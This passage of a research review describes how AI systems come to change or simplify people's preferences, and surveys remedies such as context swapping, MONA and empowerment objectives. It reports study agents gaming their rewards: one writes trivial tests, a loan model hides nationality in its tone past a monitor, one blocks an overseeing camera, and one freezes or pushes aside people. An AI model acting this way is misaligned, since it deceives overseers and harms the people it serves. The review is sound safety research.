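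Doing nothing isn't always neutral either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would count as no worse than the baseline. A robot carrying one end of a table has the same problem, since the table would fall if the robot let go. For a chat assistant, random replies would be useless as a baseline, and silence would leave the person to look for advice elsewhere.

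*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence as any difference between how a person's judgments develop with the system and how they would develop if it always did nothing. The researchers admit that this policy of doing nothing may be hard to specify in practice, and they recommend more caution about influence where the policy is hard to specify.

Companies have used other baselines. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), the furniture retailer Wayfair ran an experiment in which 95 percent of customers saw its usual recommendations and the other 5 percent saw whatever was popular. Popularity is a questionable baseline for measuring homogeneity because it points everyone to the same products. A personalized system could appear to make people more varied only because the comparison group had become more alike. The same caution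 applies to the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues, which also compared personalized recommendations with popular ones.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to build a baseline from real people's behavior. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The researchers did this for 125 histories, most from people who watched far-right content.

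The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than those that copied the person, especially when the person watched a lot of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mattered more than the recommender, which if anything had a moderating effect.

However, the real histories came from people who had used YouTube, possibly for years. If its recommendations had already shaped their tastes, this method would count those tastes as their own preferences. The automated accounts also had no tastes to change, so the experiment measures what the recommender offers, not how it changes a person's tastes over time.

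A late baseline can hide influence even in a randomized experiment. This may be why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes when they switched X's algorithm on but not when they switched it off. People started following new accounts while using the algorithm, and as a result even their chronological feeds contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. Their chronological feeds therefore still reflected the algorithm's influence. This problem would affect most people on X, since 76 percent of the participants were already using the algorithm when the study began.

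The backward estimate by Carroll and colleagues is one way to deal with this, though their networks were generally less accurate at it than at forecasting. We also can't tell from a platform's records what people were like before they joined.

### Good changes and bad ones

A penalty on induced change also penalizes changes that people would want. In the earlier soup example, a cook who always made onion soup earned 4 points per soup, while one who followed customers' orders earned 36. Showing the cook the orders would change 80 percent of the soups. A robot with a penalty weight above 40 would therefore not show the cook the orders, even though sharing them helps everyone.

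*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that tries to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Using his natural shifts as the baseline would allow for the progress he would have made alone, but not for the further help he presumably wants from the chatbot.

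As with Derek the poet, bad influence can also look acceptable when judged by natural preferences. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait is more engaging at first but then makes people lose trust in the recommendations. Someone who had seen little clickbait would still find it tempting, so a system that judges its choices by that person's preferences could keep showing clickbait to a user who is already tired of it.

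The weight β or λ is a partial answer, because it lets an important enough benefit outweigh the penalty, as when breaking eggs to make an omelette. But this works only if the reward measures the benefit. If a recommender is rewarded for engagement, a new hobby and a compulsion that produce the same number of clicks earn the same reward.

### Preferences that nobody can observe

Carroll and colleagues never observe preferences directly, even in their records of simulated users. They infer preferences from users' choices, using an assumed model of how people choose, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. A person who often watches cooking videos may love cooking, or may choose almost at random from a feed full of cooking videos.

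When the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model, its predictions stayed close to the best achievable, but they got worse when the error was larger. A wrong model also tended to predict people's picks less well. Designers could use poor prediction of picks as a warning sign, because picks can be observed in real data.

Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they prefer can help to form their preferences, because their answers depend on how someone asks. For instance, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish between immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Clicks are mostly evidence of immediate wants, so a system could leave someone's clicks unchanged while altering something more important, such as their values.

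Measuring predictability avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns what people do, not why. But it would not show whether anyone's preferences had changed or whether they were worse off.

### An incentive built into the test

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people. They made users more predictable in one region and gave the recommender an effective way to move them there. They acknowledge that real settings may not work this way. The experiment is good evidence that their method can detect and reduce such shifts when the incentive exists, but it isn't evidence that real recommenders have the incentive or that real people would move so far within so few picks.

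The penalty also worked partly because the researchers put the predictable region far from users' initial preferences and from where random recommendations would have led them. If the random recommender had also led users to 270 degrees, the comparison with natural shifts would not have penalized pushing them there.

Large-scale tests of real systems are feasible. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Netflix randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks, it showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films instead of series. The paper used the results to check a model of how recommendations affect viewing, but did not examine whether people's tastes had changed or become easier to predict.

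A similar experiment could compare an ordinary recommender with one trained with the penalty, then give everyone the same menu several weeks later. None of these studies of real users has done this. The experiment on X comes closest, but it compared only existing feeds.

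## Removing the incentive or protecting people's options

Penalizing an agent for changing people gives it a reason to avoid changing them, even in ways they would welcome. Designers can instead remove what the agent gains by changing people. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach because people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument, and an agent that gains nothing from changing people has no reason to prevent such changes. The agent may still change people by accident.

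In the soup example, a heavy penalty kept the robot from showing the cook the orders. A robot with no incentive to change the cook wouldn't avoid showing them, but it wouldn't make any effort to do so either.

### Rotating learners among partners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none is rewarded for the changes it has made. N learners train in N copies, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, a learner visits each copy at most once before the next round.

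In the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self, suppose one of five learners always cooperates and the other four always defect. If each learner stays in its own copy, the cooperator earns 0 per round and the defectors earn −0.5, so selection favors the cooperator. If the learners rotate among the copies, the cooperator always arrives after a defector and earns −1. The learner that arrives after the cooperator earns 0.5 and the other three still earn −0.5, so selection discards the cooperator.

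In both unit tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Rotation also kept every myopic Q-learner from settling on cooperation.

Rotation failed in the simulated news service. Combined with selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think rotation doesn't suit this setting, because the 20 readerships become different from one another and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

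Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the test and found that rotation at first reduced the change in readers' interests but eventually increased it. Moving between readerships slowed the recommenders' learning early on but later made them more accurate. An accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often, which in this simulation always increases their interest in those topics. Each recommender also returns to the same readership after a full round, so rotation weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

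Rotating an agent that would otherwise have one long-term partner would make it somewhat less useful. Suppose 20 kitchen robots each move to a different cook every day. The robot that lays out the ingredients for dish B still loses half a point per dish, but the other robots get most of the benefit from the cooks' new habits, so a company that compares the robots' scores would no longer favor that robot. However, the robots would have little chance to learn about their cooks. In the earlier example of a mixed population, not recognizing the cooks lowered the robot's average from 9.2 points to 6. Passing notes about each cook from robot to robot could recover much of this difference.

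Rotation also works only if the learners compete. If all 20 robots run the same policy and the company trains it on their total score, the robot that arrives the next day is effectively the same agent, and it still benefits from the previous robot's influence on the person. A chat assistant could be in this position, since a single model may serve millions of people.

### One step at a time, with an overseer

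Myopic training targets the incentive more directly, because a lasting change in a person brings reward only later. The unit tests showed that selection can restore the incentive. Myopia also makes many agents useless. In Overcooked, for example, only deliveries earn points, so a fully myopic agent would have no reason to put an onion in the pot.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the one-step training but get the foresight from an overseer. MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action the agent receives

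r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximizes this sum for the current step and ignores all later ones. An overseer would give the kitchen robot points for putting an onion in the pot because they can see where it leads. The robot would learn to stand in front of the onions only if the overseer thought this was a good idea.

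The MONA paper proves that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval of the current step.

The method was tested in three settings, none of which involved a human partner. In each, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to make its reward easier to get, much as a robot might simplify the behavior of the cook it works with.

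In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its programs scored well on these but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower, but the programs did better on the thorough tests.

In the loan experiment, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow indicated it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked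 for references to nationality missed this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

In the last setting, a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in only one.

The approval has to reflect the overseer's judgment, not what happens afterward. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision a second, frozen model then made. The first model again learned to hide the nationality, and the frozen model acted on it. A company that approved a robot's actions by checking the cook's output a month later would make the same mistake, because making the cook more predictable would raise that output.

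#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring, but they expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems became more capable.

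MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval immediately. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, which is especially problematic if the overseer is also the partner. If the cook rates each of the robot's actions, the robot gains from anything that makes the cook easier to please within a single step.

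### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Myopic training makes the agent ignore all later effects, including many harmless ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt want the agent to ignore only the effects that pass through something the designers want to protect. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

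Their method starts with a *causal influence diagram*, which uses arrows to show how an agent's action, the rest of the world and the reward affect one another. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain how to read from such a diagram what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. In the kitchen, three nodes are enough:

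- A → R
- A → Z → R

A is the robot's action, Z is the cook's habit and R is the reward. The robot's action affects the reward directly, for instance by taking time, and also indirectly by changing the cook's habit. Only the second path gives the robot an incentive to control the habit. The designers therefore mark Z as delicate and train the robot to maximize

R(a, Z(ā)),

where a is the action the robot is considering and Z(ā) is the habit the cook would have had if the robot had taken a default action ā.

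The robot in the earlier example can lay out the ingredients for B, which raises the cook's probability of making B from 0.6 to 0.95 but loses 0.5 points per dish. The default is to leave the ingredients where they are, and the robot starts on B in both cases.

| What the robot does | Actual average | Average used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ingredients alone | 6 | 6 |
| Lays out the ingredients for B | 9 | 5.5 |

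An ordinary robot lays out the ingredients, but this one doesn't, because its calculation leaves out any benefit from the cook's new habit. The robot can still adapt to changes it didn't cause. If a friend teaches the cook to make A 90 percent of the time, the robot switches to A and earns 7.2 points on average.

Suppose laying out the ingredients also saves the robot a walk, which is worth 1 point. The average used in training rises to 6.5, so the robot lays them out, and the cook still drifts toward B. The robot is no longer acting to change the cook, but the effect on the cook is the same. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require the delicate part of the world to be *stable*, meaning that such side effects are unlikely to harm it.

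#### Two tests

The first test of the method used an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, while an agent trained as if the person's position couldn't change takes the long one.

When the researchers made this agent act at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the water by accident and then took the short route. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It also shows that the method requires little of the agent, which has no reason to help the person out.

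The second test used Krueger and colleagues' news service. The researchers marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair for a recommender to win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy, replacing readers' actual interests in three different ways. One version used the interests readers started with, another used the interests they would have developed with random recommendations, and a third used a simple rule for how interests grow.

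Across 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in the simulated readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15 percent. But the interests still changed, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

#### What designers would have to know

Designers first need a correct causal diagram, which is hard to draw when it isn't clear where one part of a person's psychology ends and another begins. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical choice. They need to observe the delicate state at least partly and estimate how it would have developed under the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments alone can't determine these effects over more than one step, although a simulation can.

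Collaboration adds another difficulty, because much of an agent's useful work depends on what its partner does. When Hong and colleagues' agent put a plate next to a person in Overcooked, this helped only because the person picked it up. If the designers marked everything the person does as delicate, the agent would get no credit for placing the plate. They would have to protect the person's lasting habits while letting the agent rely on momentary reactions, but repeated reactions can become habits.

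### Protecting what people can still do

The opposite approach gives the agent a reason to preserve or expand people's options. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this has to be a separate goal. They say systems that only try to satisfy people's intentions will "optimize for human predictability", because simple goals are easier to satisfy than complicated ones. As a person keeps accepting recommendations, they consider a narrower range of choices.

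The researchers simulated systems that recommended actions truthfully and without coercion, but chance biases in the recommendations could still grow over time. When a system could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even if its effect was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They suggest a fixed limit on how much a system may influence values. The simulations support the claim that people can lose options without anyone intending it. They give weaker support to the claim that reward-maximizing agents may make people predictable, because a bias that grows by chance doesn't show that the system gained from people becoming simpler.

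Mitelut and colleagues propose to give each of a person's goals a value f, which reflects both how good the goal is for the person and how able they are to achieve it. The agent then maximizes its usual objective plus

Σ U f,

where the sum runs over the goals after the agent's action. U is 1 for a goal that kept or gained value and a different number, ζ, for a goal that lost value. Suppose the options of making tomato soup and onion soup are each worth 5 to a cook, and a recommendation would change these values to 9 and 2. A plain total would rise from 10 to 11. If ζ is 0.1, the new total is only 9 + 0.2 = 9.2, so the gain in one option doesn't make up for the loss of the other. The researchers want to include everyone whom an action affects, but acknowledge that this would take too much computation.

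### Measuring how much a person's choices matter

*Empowerment* is a way to measure a person's influence without listing their goals. It is the mutual information between what the person does and what happens later,

I = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action),

where H is entropy. Suppose a cook chooses tomato or onion soup with equal probability. If the cook always ends up making the soup they chose, I is 1 bit. If a robot blocks the way to the onions so that the cook makes tomato soup either way, I is 0. If the robot diverts only half of the cook's attempts to make onion soup, I is about 0.31 bits.

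*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a weighted measure of the person's empowerment to the agent's own reward. The designers have to choose its weight, as with the search robot's trust bonus. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an agent on empowerment alone, using neural networks to estimate how strongly the person's current action affects the future.

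A proof also links a person's empowerment to how well they achieve their goals. It assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes, that every outcome is reachable and that the horizon is long enough. Under these assumptions, the square root of the person's empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward they achieve, so increasing empowerment raises the minimum for that average. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

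Myers and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked with a program that imitated human players. The table compares its scores with those of the earlier AvE method, an agent that tried to infer the player's reward, and an agent that acted at random.

| Layout | Myers and colleagues' agent | Inferred reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
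| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the agent waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the player's lead instead of drawing them toward the fuller pot.

#### An incentive to make people less predictable

Myers and colleagues measure *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. This quantity can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions. A cook who always makes tomato soup because they love it therefore scores 0 bits, even with onions within reach. An agent that maximizes this measure would gain if the cook began choosing soups at random, so it could have an incentive to unsettle people's habits. Tests on an imitation program with fixed habits can't show whether an agent would do this to a real person.

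Older definitions avoid the problem by using the highest mutual information the person could achieve by any way of choosing. By that measure, the tomato lover has 1 bit, and the agent gains nothing from changing their taste. The effective version is easier to estimate because it needs only data on what people actually do.

Empowerment of either kind can also conflict with goals that close off options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. An assistant that protected the family's options above all else would discourage them from having the child.

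*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The method uses a language model's uncertainty about what comes next to find the points where a programmer faces an important decision, and trains the assistant to help people reach them. Such an assistant could write the predictable part of a program and leave the open choices to the programmer, so it would not depend on the programmer becoming more predictable.

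#### Freezing a bystander

Helping one person can take away another's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user and a bystander walking to their own goals in a small grid, with an assistant that moved boxes to help the user. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left them with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. The study compared an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it, using 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

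| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses empowerment: assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Bystander loses empowerment: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the last condition, the goal-inferring assistant kept freezing the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and removed it by stopping them. If so, this would be a clear case of an agent making a person predictable because someone who stands still is easier to plan around. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation already assumed that they would move at random. The researchers did not test this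 explanation separately, for instance by letting the assistant see the bystander's next move.

Their definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so chance alone could produce rates near 50 percent. The gap between 27 and 96 percent is much stronger evidence. It also shows that the objective matters more when an assistant can do more.

Maximizing the user's empowerment still harmed some bystanders. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on a bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

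Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and designers would have to decide how much weight to give each person. The simulated user and bystander also never adapted to the assistant, whereas real people would.

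### Partners that people can adjust

A person can also coordinate better with an agent by making the agent more predictable. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked partner whose behavior people could set. During training, the agent received extra rewards or penalties for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. Their sizes varied at random between episodes, and the agent could see the current values. It therefore learned many styles of play in a single policy, and a person could later choose one by setting a task as encouraged, discouraged or neutral.

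In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent on neutral settings and with another agent that had trained only with copies of itself. The adjustable agent earned higher scores on four of the five layouts. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one of the two players can do any of the tasks that the settings cover.

Another 116 people then played with the adjustable agent under three conditions, in which they could choose its settings, see settings they couldn't change, or see no settings. With the score held constant, they found the partner they controlled more effective and more enjoyable than the other two, and most chose it for their final round. They rated it as no more predictable than the partner with visible fixed settings, so seeing the settings seems to have been enough for predictability, and people valued control for something else.

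People didn't always choose the settings with the highest scores, even though they earned a bonus for each dish. On three layouts, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. These choices could also reflect a wish for a clear division of labor, or for a particular job in the kitchen.

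These settings let people plan around the agent without changing their own habits, but they don't remove the agent's incentive to change people. A robot that a cook has told to deliver soup still gets more reward if the cook fills the pots on a regular schedule, and the settings don't prevent it from encouraging the cook to do so.
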